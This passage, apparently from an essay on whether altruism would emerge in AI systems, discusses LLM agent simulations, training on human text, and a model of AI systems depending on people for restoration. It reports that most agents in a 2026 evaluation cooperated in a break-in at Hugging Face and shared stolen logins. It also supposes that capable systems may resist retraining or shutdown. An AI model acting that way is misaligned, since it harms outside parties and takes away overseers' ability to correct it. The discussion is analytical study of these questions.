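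Random changes to the farms' principles contributed to the decline, along with selection. Each round, every farm had a 25% chance of having one of its ten possible principles rewritten at random, so any given principle had a 2.5% chance of being replaced. At that rate, only about 8% of the original principles would survive 100 rounds even without selection, unless the agents restored them. All four kinds of farm faced the same rate, so the differences between them are still informative. But how quickly altruism disappeared depends on Chassang's settings, which he chose partly to make the simulations cheaper.

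### Why kind language models are weak evidence

Chassang's agents started with what their language model had learned from human writing. He notes that this writing includes discussions of charity and business ethics, which might bring sharing back after it had disappeared from a farm.

Kindness in language models is weak evidence of convergence because the models learn from enormous amounts of human text. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, point out that most of the models' experience is therefore second-hand. When a model comforts a grieving user, it may be drawing on thousands of people who comforted others in writing. Its kindness is more like a trait inherited from a common ancestor than one that evolved separately.

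Companies also train models to be helpful by having people compare answers and making the kinds they prefer more common. Sekatskaya lists this training and human text as the two ways AI systems can acquire our values. A considerate answer can win approval whether or not anything like concern produced it, so this training tells us little about what would emerge without it.

For the same reason, bad behaviour by language models is weak evidence against convergence. In 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They shared discoveries and login details on a message board. Chassang quotes one agent that called such an attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join. The attackers cooperated with each other while harming outsiders, much as chimpanzees do on raids. But the agents had learned from text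 that describes many human raids and break-ins, so neither the attack nor the refusal shows how minds without our culture would behave.

A better experiment would use no human text and would reward agents only for their own success. The agents would meet often, choose their partners, and sometimes encounter one that could never repay them. If they kept helping such partners even when no other agent could see it, and researchers could rule out simpler explanations such as habit, the broad claim would have much stronger support than it has now.

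### Would AI systems depend on us?

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to study when he would be right. Copies of an AI system can share weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and computers, so one failure may disable many of them at once. If people then restore mainly the systems that have helped them, helping people makes a system more likely to survive such a failure.

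Suppose that in nine seasons out of ten, selfish systems double in number while helpful ones grow by half, because helping uses resources. In the tenth season, all the systems fail, and people restore half of the helpful ones but only 1% of the selfish ones. Over all ten seasons, the selfish systems multiply by 2⁹ × 0.01, or about 5, and the helpful ones by 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or about 19. But if people can't tell them apart and restore half of each, the selfish systems multiply by 256 and the helpful ones still by about 19. The result is the same if half of each kind can restore themselves without us.

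Lo and Zhao think both conditions could weaken over time. AI systems may become better at restoring themselves. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and its benefits go to everyone. Even if some helpful behaviour persisted, there might be too little of it for humans to survive. In the model, a system can also be helpful without caring about anyone.

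Dependence matters less if one side is much more powerful, because the stronger side may be able to take what it needs. Mossakowski and Grass argue that stable mutual altruism requires each side to know what the other wants, believe the other is trying to provide it, and be able to detect betrayal. They think current AI development meets none of these conditions.

The table lists conditions linked to care or helping in animals, with an assessment of whether each holds between people and current AI systems. None of them guarantees care, and designers might be able to build care into an AI without them. But where a condition is missing, we can't count on it to make AI systems kind to us.

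| Condition | Example in animals | Does it hold between people and AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Older siblings are usually the first to adopt orphaned chimpanzees | No |
| Care of young | Marmosets, which raise young together, readily feed their groupmates | No. People train AI systems, but neither side evolved by raising the other's young |
| Interdependence | Vampire bats can starve without partners that share blood | Partly. AI systems need people for electricity, hardware and repairs, but may need them less as they become more autonomous |
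| Comparable power | Tolerant macaques console others, while more despotic ones do not | Not reliably. People can still retrain AI systems or shut them down, but more capable systems may be able to resist |
| Repeated contact | Rats free strangers of a strain they have lived with | Often, although many systems remember little from one conversation to the next |
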